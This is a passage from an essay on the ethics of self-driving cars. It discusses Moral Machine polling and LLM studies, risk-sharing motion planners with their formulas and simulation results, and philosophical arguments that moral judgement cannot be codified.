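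This is a fair but partial answer to Harris, since a government can study public opinion without obeying it. But the same article ends with the hope that communities will decide what is right and that machines will then "unerringly follow these moral preferences". The voting system goes further, because it uses the poll to choose the victim whenever the law does not settle the matter. Three of the Moral Machine's researchers helped to design that system, and Hubert Etienne criticised it in particular in a 2021 paper on the "dark side" of the Moral Machine. Etienne argues that methods for combining preferences are unsuitable for ethical decisions, and that the experiment's fame has narrowed the debate about self-driving cars at the expense of other moral issues.

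Defenders of voting can answer in two ways. One is to treat votes as evidence about what is right. Noothigattu and colleagues quote an earlier suggestion that combining many people's moral views may cancel out their individual mistakes. But mistakes cancel out only when they point in different directions, so voting would not remove a prejudice that most voters share, such as the bias against people of low status that Moral Machine users disowned on the sliders.

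The better argument for letting the public choose is that voting is a fair way to settle questions on which reasonable people disagree, whether or not it finds the truth. That argument suits a question like how many broken legs equal a death. But democracies usually do more than add up private responses. They allow argument, give each citizen one vote, hold someone accountable for the result and protect minorities from the majority. The old and the homeless have most to lose from the preferences the Moral Machine recorded, and nothing in the experiment ensured that they had a proportionate say.

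Daniel Callahan helped found the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute. In the center's *Driverless Cars*, he doubts that philosophers can supply an exact moral algorithm and predicts that drivers, manufacturers, insurers and regulators will muddle through to sensible agreements by democratic means. This would require companies to be open about their failures. Such agreements would have a better claim to legitimacy than a poll, though they might not give engineers exact weights.

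### Language models and the same dilemmas

Researchers now put Moral Machine dilemmas to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of such models, among them GPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek, on up to 10,000 scenarios each. For every model, Takemoto calculated the nine AMCEs and measured how far they were from the human averages of the original experiment:

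D = √[ Σ (m(j) − h(j))² ]

Here m(j) is the model's AMCE for factor j, and h(j) is the human AMCE. In the study, better alignment with human preferences means a smaller D.

Larger models came closer to the human averages. A model with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) had a D about 21% lower, so halving D would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, especially small ones. Takemoto had to use published size estimates for some commercial models.

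Takemoto describes these results as improvements in moral judgement, but the measure cannot establish that. The human averages include a preference for people of high status, so a model that treated executives and homeless people alike would move closer to those averages if it learned to favour executives. A model that gave age no weight but otherwise matched the averages would have a D of 0.49. That would count as badly aligned, even though ignoring age is what the German rules require and what most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted. The averages are also worldwide, so they may not match the preferences of any one country. Finally, the test has models choose between outcomes in written descriptions where every death is certain, which does not show how they would drive.

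Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a very small network, with about 104,000 parameters, directly on the human answers. It predicted 77% of the choices in scenarios it had not seen. They also measured how much each character's presence in a group changed the network's preference for that group. A pregnant woman raised it by 12 percentage points and a baby in a stroller by 11. A criminal lowered it by 10 points, an old woman by 6, a cat by 5 and a homeless person by 4. The network learned to predict a crowd's choices, including the crowd's prejudices, though Goel and colleagues take its accuracy as a sign that moral competence doesn't require a large model.

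They also traced the penalty for criminals mainly to the first of the network's two layers, and suggested that engineers could remove such a bias there without retraining on different data. The technique might be useful, but the penalty for criminals and the bonus for children come from the same voters. An engineer who removes one and keeps the other is overruling the public on that point, and needs a reason other than the votes for doing so.

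## The case for sharing out everyday risk

The positions described so far mostly concern what a car should do when someone is about to be hurt. Such emergencies are rare, but on every trip a car adjusts its speed at crossings, its distance from cyclists and its position in the lane, and each adjustment slightly raises or lowers somebody's chance of injury. Some philosophers and engineers therefore think that the ethical questions about self-driving cars arise mainly in ordinary driving, and they want designers to ask how to share out this risk fairly.

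### Crossings, lanes and small risks

When the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich joined lab meetings at Stanford's Center for Automotive Research, he expected to discuss whether a car should save its passengers or pedestrians. He recalls in The Conversation that the engineers wanted to talk about how a car should approach a crosswalk. This was harder than it sounded, because any car going faster than walking pace may hit a child who runs into the road at the last second. Cars that never exceeded walking pace would be too slow to be useful, so someone has to decide how much safety to give up for mobility.

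Suppose a car takes a tenth of a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and a child steps out 10 metres ahead. At 30 km/h the car stops after about 5 metres. At 50 km/h it is still travelling at about 27 km/h when it reaches the child, and by then no crash rule can undo the earlier choice of speed. But slowing from 50 to 30 km/h for the 50 metres before a crossing adds 2.4 seconds to the journey, or about 670 hours for every million times a car does it.

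Because an engineer makes this choice for a whole fleet, "algorithms become policy", as Himmelreich puts it. Training cars to imitate people would not avoid the problem, because people yield unfairly. Himmelreich cites researchers in Portland who found that black pedestrians waiting to cross were passed by twice as many cars as white pedestrians were, and waited a third longer.

In 2016, the transportation researcher Noah Goodall proposed that designers treat collision decisions as risk management rather than as trolley problems. They would estimate how likely each bad event is and how much harm it would do, then decide how much risk to accept and who should bear it. Geisslinger and colleagues cite Goodall for two advantages of this approach: engineers can explain the resulting decisions, and it applies to all kinds of driving, including dilemmas.

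Companies have considered similar ideas. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes patents in which Google, and later Waymo, rank manoeuvres by expected utility. Another Google patent covers a car's position within its lane. The car might move away from a truck even if this brings it closer to a small car on the other side, or it might leave more room for vulnerable road users. The patents show that engineers have considered both options, but they do not show what cars on the road do.

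Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a car driving between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. The numbers here are invented. On a scale from 0 to 1, a collision with the lorry would do 0.4 harm to the car's passenger, and a collision with the cyclist would do 0.6 harm to the cyclist. Each risk is the number of collisions per million passes multiplied by the harm.

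| Position in lane | Lorry collisions | Cyclist collisions | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer the cyclist | 6 | 15 | 2.4 | 9.0 | 11.4 |
| Middle | 10 | 10 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Nearer the lorry | 15 | 6 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 9.6 |

A car that protects only its passenger moves away from the lorry and towards the cyclist. Compared with driving in the middle, this lowers the passenger's risk by 1.6 and raises the cyclist's by 3.0. A car that minimises total risk moves towards the lorry. Driving in the middle results in the fewest collisions and the smallest gap between the two people's risks. Almost every pass ends without a collision, so neither the passenger nor the cyclist would know which rule the car was following.

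### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp designed their planner, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, for choices of this kind. For each possible path, it calculates the risk to every road user it has detected by multiplying the probability of a collision by the estimated harm.

The harm estimate starts from the change of speed that a collision would force on each party. For road user A hitting road user B,

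Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × √( v(A)² + v(B)² − 2 v(A) v(B) cos α )

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. The square root is the speed at which they meet, and the fraction in front gives the lighter party the larger share of it. A 1.5-tonne car that hits a 15-tonne lorry takes about 91% of the change in speed. When the same car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist takes about 94%. A second formula turns the change of speed into harm:

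H = 1 / (1 + e^(c0 − c1 Δv − c(area)))

This is an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 towards 1 as Δv grows. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and people outside them, so that H matches the probability of at least a serious injury. The term c(area) depends on which part of the vehicle is struck.

A path lasts several seconds, and the chances of hitting the same cyclist at different moments are not independent. The planner therefore takes the highest value along the path as that road user's risk instead of adding the values up.

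Next, the planner sorts the paths into four levels of validity and considers only those in the best level available. One requirement for validity is that no risk exceeds a maximum acceptable value, which can stop the car from overtaking a cyclist when it could stay behind. If some paths are fully valid, the planner picks the one with the lowest combined cost for risk, comfort and progress. Otherwise, it minimises the risk cost alone. Geisslinger and colleagues do not specify the maximum. They compare it to a speed limit, because governments already accept some danger in exchange for mobility when they set one.

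The remaining four principles enter the risk cost:

risk cost = wB × B + wE × E + wM × M − (wB / n) × D

B is the utilitarian term, the average risk over all n road users. E stands for equal treatment, and is the average difference in risk across all pairs of road users. M stands for priority to the worst-off, and is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on the path, raised to a power γ of at least 1. Unlike Leben's maximin rule, which compares chances of survival, M ignores how likely the harm is. Each w is a weight.

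D accounts for responsibility by multiplying each person's risk by a number q and adding up the results. The value of q ranges from 0 to just under 1 and is higher the more responsible the person is for the danger. Subtracting D has the same effect as counting each person's risk at (1 − q) of its normal value in the average. Because q is always below 1, endangering a rule-breaker never counts as a benefit in itself. The other two terms still count that person in full.

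The planner assigns responsibility on three grounds. The first is breaking a traffic rule. The planner calculates the area each road user could legally and physically reach, and holds them responsible for a collision they could cause only by leaving it. Second, motor vehicles always get a small amount of responsibility, q, because their mass and speed create most of the danger in traffic. Third, a driver who runs into the vehicle in front is assigned responsibility because they had more power to prevent the collision. Geisslinger and colleagues hope that the responsibility term will discourage people from deliberately stepping out to make a car stop. They concede Kauppinen's point that software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one running for their life.

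In the lane example, M is the same at all three positions because the worst possible harm is always 0.6. If nobody is at fault and the weights are equal, the other terms add up to 5.0 + 2.0 = 7.0 in the middle and 4.8 + 2.4 = 7.2 nearer the lorry, so the car stays in the middle. If the weight on equality is less than half the weight on average risk, the car moves towards the lorry. The result also depends on who counts as part of the scene. If the planner includes the lorry driver, who is at practically no risk, E is the same for both positions, and the car moves towards the lorry however heavily the designer weights equality.

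### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of test problems for motion planners. Some scenarios are recordings of real traffic in the United States, Europe and China, while researchers wrote others by hand to be dangerous. The ethical planner gave equal weight to all its principles except responsibility, which was left out because the simulated road users follow fixed paths and cannot react to the car, so it makes little sense to ask whether they could have avoided a collision.

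Most risks were close to zero, so Geisslinger and colleagues looked at the 100 highest for each group. Both the ethical and the selfish planner lowered these risks for everyone, compared with the standard planner. The car's own risks were similar under both, but the risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were significantly lower under the ethical planner. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than people in cars, because a collision hurts them more.

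The simulations give better evidence that the ethical planner lowers estimated risk than that it prevents injuries. For people outside the car, total harm in the simulated accidents was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and to the small number of accidents.

In later runs, Geisslinger tested three of the principles separately. Minimising average risk led to the least harm overall. The equality principle did more harm to the car's occupants and much less to pedestrians and cyclists. The planner that considered only the worst possible harm produced the highest peak risks for every group, probably because it allows a likely collision if that makes an unlikely one less severe. When Geisslinger combined the principles using weights from a survey, the car's own average risk was still tiny but about 49% higher than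 under the selfish planner (0.0000342 compared with 0.0000229).

### Learning to keep risk within a budget

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the same harm model and three of the same principles, again without responsibility, to train a neural network by reinforcement learning. Their system, EthicAR, earns rewards for ordinary good driving, such as 25 points for arriving, and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Li and Okhrin keep the ethical cost separate from this reward and put a limit, η, on it:

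maximise expected reward, subject to expected ethical cost ≤ η

Dangerous moments are so rare in recorded traffic that a network can learn almost nothing from them, so Li and Okhrin replayed them more often during training. They trained the network on 1,300 scenes from Waymo's public recordings of American traffic and tested it on 75 others. The table compares its average risks under the strictest limit, 0.6, with those of a network trained without any risk cost and one trained with the ethical cost as an ordinary penalty in its reward.

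| Network | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Ethical cost as a penalty | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| EthicAR, counting only the car's risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR, counting everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |

In one test, the car follows a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. The network without a risk cost and two reduced versions of EthicAR try to squeeze past. The full version of EthicAR stays behind the cyclist.

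Li and Okhrin conclude that counting the risk to others also makes the car itself safer. Their figures support this only in part. Under the loosest limit, the selfish version had the lower risk to itself, 0.025 compared with 0.031. Even in the table, where risk to others falls from 0.398 to 0.071, the selfish version accounts for about nine tenths of the fall. Most of the benefit seems to come from training a car to avoid danger at all, and much less from counting other people's danger. The remaining fall, from 0.099 to 0.071, is also small compared with the variation between scenes (standard deviation about 0.07).

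The limit protects individuals less than it may appear to, because it applies to a car's expected cost, which is an average. A car could stay within it by driving very safely most of the time and occasionally putting one cyclist in serious danger. Geisslinger and colleagues' maximum, by contrast, applies to each path.

### Risk from the other driver's seat

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that two road users can face different risks in the same encounter. A self-driving car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead has data on both vehicles' positions and its own planned move, but the other driver lacks this information and may swerve or brake in surprise. The paper's planner therefore also estimates how uncertain other people are about the car's next move.

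They criticise the 2023 planner for considering risk only from the car's own perspective. The criticism is fair about uncertainty. They also say the planner ignores differences in severity, but this seems wrong because its harm formula gives the lighter party the larger change in speed.

Tolksdorf and colleagues tested the egoistic, altruistic and collective versions of their risk cost in 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where traffic merges, and 65 recorded on an American highway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic version and three times with each of the other two, assuming low, moderate or high uncertainty among the other drivers. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one lowered the risk cost for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic version had the highest total risk cost, because it put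 the car in considerable danger without making others much safer than the collective version did.

Fairness slowed the passengers only slightly. At the T-junctions, where the egoistic car tended to turn in front of approaching traffic, it covered an average of 52.3 metres per scenario. The collective car usually let the other vehicle go first and still covered between 51.7 and 52.0 metres. In one merging scenario, the collective car even took a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its path, though it waited for a wider one when they couldn't.

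These results depend on a guess about what other drivers expect. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the three levels of uncertainty by hand because models that could estimate them barely exist yet.

### Choosing the weights

Tolksdorf and colleagues' collective cost is close to plain utilitarianism, since it adds the car's risk to everyone else's and counts both equally. The 2023 planner uses a more general formula, which becomes utilitarian if the designer sets the weights on equality and worst harm to zero and ignores responsibility. The risk cost is then just the average expected harm. Under other settings, the cost also depends on who bears the risk, which a strict utilitarian would reject. But the planner still trades each concern against the others, so a large enough fall in total risk can outweigh any amount of inequality.

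This approach therefore extends utilitarian optimisation more than it replaces it. The cap on risk is the part most like a right, but the car may exceed it when every path does. Utilitarians need not use the average, either. Krügel and Uhl point out that a utilitarian clearly prefers one certain death to two, but may or may not prefer a one-in-two chance of one death to a one-in-three chance of two. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.50 rather than 0.67), but caring only about consequences doesn't settle how cautious to be about the worse outcome.

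Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, objected to how the 2023 planner combines its principles. By Tolksdorf and colleagues' account, they argued that it takes some principles out of context and that these can directly oppose each other. Suppose one path puts a passenger at a risk of 2 and a cyclist at 6, while another puts both at 6, and the worst possible harm is the same on both paths. If the planner gives equal weight to the average risk and the difference between the two risks, the first path scores 4 + 4 = 8 and the second scores 6 + 0 = 6. The planner prefers the lower score, so it takes the second path, which is worse for the passenger and no better for the cyclist. Philosophers call this levelling down. With two people, it happens whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on average risk. A designer can avoid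 it by choosing a lower weight, but then needs a reason for that number.

Geisslinger and colleagues wanted the weights to come from a social consensus, and Geisslinger tried to find one with an online survey. Participants, as outside observers, chose between two ways of dividing risk between two people. In one question, option A gave the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and left the second person safe. Option B gave the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second person a 20% chance of the maximum harm of 1.0. The average risk per person is 0.24 in both options. Someone who wants equal risks would pick B, and someone who wants to avoid the worst harm would pick A.

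Geisslinger calculated the weights that best fitted each person's answers to nine such questions. Across 247 people, the weights averaged 53.5% for minimising total risk, 34.7% for protecting the worst-off and 11.7% for equality. Some combination of the three principles fitted all nine answers for 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% for random answers. But the weights varied widely between participants, most of whom were young German men.

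The weights may also not transfer from the survey to the road. The example question uses chances of between 20% and 80%, whereas the car's average risk in the simulation was about 3 in 100,000. When risks are this low, the worst-harm term, which ignores probability, could outweigh the others. A possible harm of 0.3 would count for thousands of times as much as the average risk. The power γ is meant to shrink this term, but it would have to be about 9 to reduce 0.3 to the size of the average risk. Equal weights therefore may not give the terms equal influence, and γ, a technical-looking number that no participant voted on, may matter more than the percentages.

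Krügel and Uhl asked about much smaller risks. In a representative survey of 1,807 people in Germany, each participant saw a self-driving car between two other road users and moved it to the left or right. The middle position minimised the chance of a collision, and any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more occupants. They did so just as much when they imagined riding in the self-driving car, even though this raised their own risk. They also left a cyclist a little more room, but that difference was not statistically significant. In the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, by contrast, people preferred to buy cars that protected them. People may accept a slightly higher risk for others' benefit but refuse certain death.

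Krügel and Uhl later repeated the comparison with almost 11,000 people in eight countries. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (2025) reports that preferences were very similar across cultures, and that the vast majority of participants did not simply minimise the chance of an accident. Countries might therefore agree on everyday risk more easily than on whom to save in a crash. But these answers show only that people care about how many people could be harmed as well as how likely an accident is, which a utilitarian would expect. They do not show how much weight people would give to equality.

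*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) adds legality, efficiency and social norms to the considerations that people may rank differently, and includes policymakers among the people whose reasons count. A broader list may describe driving better, but designers must then choose more weights.

### What a simulator can show about fairness

Researchers can use a simulator to show that changing the objective changes who bears the risk, because they can run identical scenes with different planners. Simulations are weaker evidence of how large the change would be on real roads. Geisslinger chose many scenes because they were hard, and warns that they don't represent normal traffic. In the CommonRoad tests, other road users never braked or moved aside for the car, and Li and Okhrin assumed that their car perceived its surroundings reliably. Researchers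 also mostly measured fairness with the same risk estimates that the planner was minimising. If those estimates understate the danger to cyclists, the planner will give cyclists too little room and still be scored as fair.

Judging fairness scene by scene can also make risk less equal over a whole trip. In the lane example, the middle position divided the risk between passenger and cyclist most equally. Suppose, though, that 40 cars pass the cyclist on one trip, while each passenger passes only two cyclists. If every car keeps to the middle, the cyclist's risk over the trip is 240 per million and each passenger's is 8. If every car moves nearer the lorry, the figures are 144 and 12, which are much more equal. A planner that compares only the road users around it at one moment cannot take into account how often each person is exposed to risk.

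Koopman and Widen argue that an acceptably safe self-driving car must do more than lower total risk. They list avoiding a shift of risk onto vulnerable groups as a separate requirement. Meeting that requirement would take injury figures for each kind of road user, adjusted for how much each group travels. Crash records might also reveal programming that favours passengers, without access to a company's weights. Geisslinger notes that if manufacturers put their passengers first, collisions between self-driving cars and lorries could fall faster than other kinds of crash.

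## The case that moral judgement cannot be fixed in advance

In every proposal so far, people write, vote on or train an objective before the car meets the situation. Some philosophers object to this. They think a good driver in a hard case relies on judgement, which no formula can replace, however wisely people choose the weights. They have four arguments for this view, which writers often conflate, although a reply that defeats one may not defeat the others.

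### Deciding what the situation is

The formula for expected harm adds up possible injuries to a list of people, so someone must first decide who belongs on the list and what counts as an injury. Suppose a car detects an adult in its lane 40 metres ahead, waving both arms. The person could be a police officer directing traffic, a driver warning of a crash around the bend, or a thief who wants the car to stop. The right response differs in each case, and the objective function can't rank the options until the software has interpreted the scene. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) mentions police hand signals and the many unwritten rules of city traffic as cases where human judgement seems indispensable.

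What counts as harm is also open to interpretation. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner estimates harm from the change of speed in a collision. If a car passes 20 centimetres from a cyclist without touching them, that measure records no harm, though the cyclist may be too frightened to ride again. A car that blocks the entrance to a fire station also does no harm by this measure, because the people waiting for the fire engine are far beyond the range of its sensors.

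Nassim JafariNaimi made interpretation central to the dispute in *Our Bodies in the Trolley's Path* (2017). As Nyholm reports, JafariNaimi argues that ethical situations have "a deep sense of uncertainty and an organic character", that our own place in them matters greatly, and that our actions have consequences far beyond the immediate outcome. "Organic" seems to mean that a real situation takes shape as people respond to it, rather than coming already divided into options and outcomes, as a trolley case does. A principle that solves the trolley case may therefore fail in a real case that looks similar.

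An engineer can reply that planners already handle uncertainty by weighting each interpretation by its probability, as in the earlier case of objects that may be people or plastic sheets. This works well when the planner's list of interpretations includes the correct one. If the developers never thought of a driver waving to warn of a crash, that interpretation has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. A human driver may never have seen this either, but can usually work out what the waving means. Networks that learn from large amounts of recorded driving don't need a hand-written list and may manage some of these cases too, though cars have misread real scenes with fatal results.

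According to a summary of *Smart Cars/Moral Algorithms*, JafariNaimi also rejects "false binary trade-offs" and suggests that concern for people killed by cars should lead us to rethink mobility and the design of cities. If a car kills a child on a fast road beside a school, the road is at fault as well as the steering, which is a good reason to change the road. In the meantime, cars will still face emergencies on existing roads. The argument from interpretation is a strong objection to trusting an objective function alone, because a planner with excellent moral weights will still act badly if its interpretation of the scene is wrong, but the argument provides no way to drive without an objective.

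### Cases that no rulebook foresees

The argument from uncodifiability holds that no finite set of rules captures what a person of good judgement would do in every case, so it would apply even to a car that understood every scene perfectly. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) quotes the argument's best-known modern statement, from the philosopher John McDowell's 1979 paper "Virtue and Reason". McDowell credits Aristotle with the idea that the best generalisations about how to behave are true only for the most part. He argues that if people tried to turn their idea of virtue into a code, however subtle, cases "would inevitably turn up" in which applying it mechanically would strike them as wrong.

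Driving provides plenty of examples. A car should normally slow down for a pedestrian at the kerb. But on a street with two lanes in the same direction, slowing down may encourage the pedestrian to step out in front of a car in the other lane, whose driver can't see them. A programmer could add an exception for such streets, but the car should still slow down if the pedestrian is a small child who is about to run out anyway, so the programmer would have to qualify the exception too.

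Jonathan Dancy takes a more radical position, moral particularism. He thinks that moral judgement always responds to the particular case and doesn't rest on general principles at all. The same feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another, as slowing down does here. A simple weighted sum can't represent this, because it gives each feature the same weight in every case. Noothigattu and colleagues' voting model, for example, has one weight for each of 23 features. Covering every pair of features would take another 253 weights, and covering every group of three another 1,771. Computers can handle far more than that, but a particularist would say that no list of relevant combinations is ever complete.

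Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used uncodifiability against autonomous weapons in 2015. They wanted an objection that would survive any improvement in technology, and Philosophical Disquisitions sets out their reasoning in three steps:

1. An autonomous weapon could exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement were codifiable, because programmers build machines out of explicit instructions.
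2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Autonomous weapons therefore cannot exercise moral judgement.

The steps apply equally to a self-driving car. Purves and colleagues leave open what judgement requires instead of rules. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and particular verdicts until they fit together. They think a programmed machine can have none of these, and cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a list of instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge people use to make decisions.

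A committed utilitarian will reject the second step. Utilitarianism has one basic principle, and McDowell's evidence against such principles is that applying them mechanically sometimes strikes people as wrong. The utilitarian can answer that people are sometimes mistaken about this. Uncodifiability therefore isn't a neutral reason to reject utilitarian optimisation, because anyone who accepts it has already decided that utilitarianism is false.

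Even a utilitarian has to accept the weaker claim that people need judgement to apply any rule. Hübner and White's rule against drawing in uninvolved people requires someone to decide who is involved. A second rule could define "involved", but applying that definition would also take judgement. Engineers end the regress by having the perception software attach a label, such as "pedestrian" or "in path", which the planner uses as a fixed input. The most questionable moral step may then be the labelling, which nobody thought of as a moral decision.

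Purves and colleagues also face the objection that machines without moral judgement may still do better than people who have it. They distinguish three kinds of mistake. A car makes an empirical mistake if it takes a pedestrian for a shadow, a practical mistake if it brakes too late, and a moral mistake if it perceives and reacts correctly but gives the wrong weight to what is at stake. They accept that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes. Philosophical Disquisitions compares a hypothetical soldier with sound moral judgement, who still attacks the wrong target 20% of the time, with a machine that has no moral judgement but does so only 5% of the time. It is hard to see why anyone should prefer the soldier. Purves and colleagues accept that their own objection to such machines can be outweighed in this way, and the same reasoning favours a safer car over a driver with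 moral judgement.

### Right results without reasons

Even if all these problems were solved and a machine always did what a wise person would do, Purves and colleagues would still object, because the machine would not act for moral reasons. Dombrovszki quotes their example of how the reason for an act changes its moral character. Someone who gives Mary flowers to cheer her up acts generously, while someone who gives her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous acts spitefully.

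Their main example is a sociopathic soldier in a just war. He takes no pleasure in killing, but other people's suffering gives him no reason to hold back. He likes following orders, attacks only legitimate targets and never uses excessive force. They argue that anyone who is uneasy about sending him to war should be just as uneasy about sending a machine, which has no moral reasons either.

Purves and colleagues hope to exempt driverless cars from their objection to autonomous weapons. They point out that cars have peaceful purposes and rarely face lethal choices, whereas weapons make such choices all the time. But they do not insist on this distinction. They would set a high bar for any machine that makes life-or-death decisions, and find it plausible that "no autonomous system could meet this bar".

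Dombrovszki finds the distinction weak, partly because Purves and colleagues never say how many lethal decisions would be too many. Rarity is also less reassuring for a fleet than for a single car, because if one car in 10,000 faces such a choice in a year, a fleet of ten million will face a thousand. Dombrovszki adds that armies hold commanders responsible for what soldiers do under orders, so it may be enough for the commanders to have the right intentions. Developers also deliberately leave moral sense out of military robots so that the robots follow directions precisely.

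Dombrovszki's remarks about commanders and developers suggest an answer for cars. If an airbag kills a small child, people ask whether its designers had good reasons for the force they chose. Nobody complains that the airbag inflated without a moral reason. If a self-driving car is a tool in the same sense, the demand for moral reasons applies to the people who set its objective. Purves and colleagues' argument works only if the car is enough of an agent to need reasons of its own but not enough of one to have them. A planner that compares hundreds of paths is more complicated than an airbag, but it isn't obvious why that would make it need its own reasons.

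The theory of meaningful human control takes a similar position. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) traces it to concerns about weapons and to a 2018 account by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. Under its "tracking" condition, an automated system should respond to the reasons of the relevant people, such as passengers, cyclists and lawmakers. A car must leave a cyclist more room when the cyclist has reason to want it, but it doesn't need to understand why. Engineers can therefore test whether a car meets the condition without answering questions about the inner life of machines.

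### What people give up

In a 2014 essay on automated ethics, Tom Chatfield worries about the people who hand over the choice. Chatfield imagines a car that will automatically avoid killing a bus full of children, at great risk to its own driver, and asks whether any driver should be able to switch this off and, if not, why we should stop there. Once people can automate decisions that are too fast for their own reactions and instincts, perhaps they should not trust themselves even to assess the situation. Chatfield thinks the trolley problem disturbs people partly because it suggests that a program could work out the better action, and that the right program might be ethically superior to us.

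Each step towards that conclusion looks reasonable, but together the steps leave the decision with the car and give people no way to take it back. The reasoning is that a driver who would fail to save the children should let the car do it, and that a driver who might wrongly disable the system should not have the switch.

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If treatment stops, the father will die and his organs will save three people. If it continues, he will probably live another decade with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults a phone app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps soundly. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage. Sparrow argues that Brian is sensible but that Adam's reasoning is a caricature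 of moral thought, even if the app's answer is right. A moral dilemma belongs to a particular person, whereas a calculation is the same whoever does it. Adam also can't pass his responsibility to the app, so any remorse he later feels will be about his own decision.

The example is persuasive about Adam, but nobody is in his position when a self-driving car crashes. The passenger may be asleep, and the engineer who set the weights knew nothing about the people involved. Sparrow might regard this as the problem, because such a choice should weigh on somebody. But people sometimes have good reason to make life-or-death choices impersonal. Many health systems use a points formula to decide which patient gets the next donated kidney, partly because a doctor might favour a patient they knew or liked. Strangers on a road have a similar interest in impartial treatment.

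Chatfield's essay also contains evidence against relying on personal judgement. *The trolley problem and self-driving cars*, by Wei, quotes a passage in which Chatfield notes that people's opinions about right and wrong vary wildly with how the trolley story is told. Pushing a man to his death feels far worse than killing him from ten miles away, even to those who accept that it is no worse in theory. If judgement is this unstable, a fixed rule may be an improvement. But the people who choose the rule are swayed by the same things, and their choice will govern millions of trips. In a later essay, *There's no such thing as ethical AI*, Chatfield asks for "the capacity passionately to contest" the priorities of powerful automated systems. Manufacturers could provide this by publishing their cars' objectives and letting the public challenge them, without giving drivers an off switch.

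### Drivers, designers and lawmakers

All four arguments assume that a pre-set objective replaces judgement, but the case for planning crashes in advance began with the point that drivers in an emergency act by reflex rather than judgement. Even a person with the practical wisdom Aristotle described would do no better in that last second than anyone else.

This reply is convincing about the last second before a collision, but much less so about the minute before it. A driver who sees balloons tied to a gate and cars parked along the verge may guess that there is a children's party and slow down, although no child is in sight. A driver who sees a cyclist glance over one shoulder may wait before overtaking. Such judgements often decide whether an emergency happens at all. A self-driving car takes over these decisions too, so defenders of pre-set objectives also need to explain how it will make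 them.

They can say that judgement has moved to the designers and lawmakers who decide beforehand how cars should behave. These people exercise real judgement, and engineers can add what they know about children's parties and cyclists to the objective. Laws such as speed limits work in the same way. A limit is too low for some drivers on some days and too high for others, but few people think legislators should therefore leave speed to each driver's judgement.

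Aristotle considered this reply in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he accepts that laws have to be general and will therefore sometimes give the wrong result. His remedy is equity, by which a judge corrects the law in a particular case by asking what the lawmaker would have said if present. Modern legal systems do something similar when a police officer ignores a technical offence or a court accepts a plea of necessity. The German commission's 2017 statement that genuine dilemmas cannot be standardised fits this tradition.

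A self-driving car has no such second stage. A company may change the objective after a bad outcome, but that comes too late for the person who was hurt. The reply about designers therefore works best for situations they foresaw, or similar ones, and is weaker for the rest, where judgement matters most.

### Learning from people's verdicts

A car could perhaps learn judgement without anyone writing it down, an objection Philosophical Disquisitions raises against Purves and colleagues. Children learn to be considerate from examples and correction, and few adults could state all the rules they follow. Machine learning lets a system infer its own principles from many sample cases, so its programmer doesn't have to list them. A computer that copied the workings of a human brain wouldn't need a list either.

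The reply shows that the word "codifiable" is ambiguous. McDowell's claim concerns rules that people can state and apply. A trained network is a code in one sense, because it consists of a finite set of numbers and instructions, but nobody could read those numbers as rules of conduct. If a human brain is a physical system that a computer could imitate, then judgement can run on a computer even though nobody can write it down as principles. The first step in Purves and colleagues' argument therefore fails as they state it. Whether any existing training method produces good judgement is a separate, practical question.

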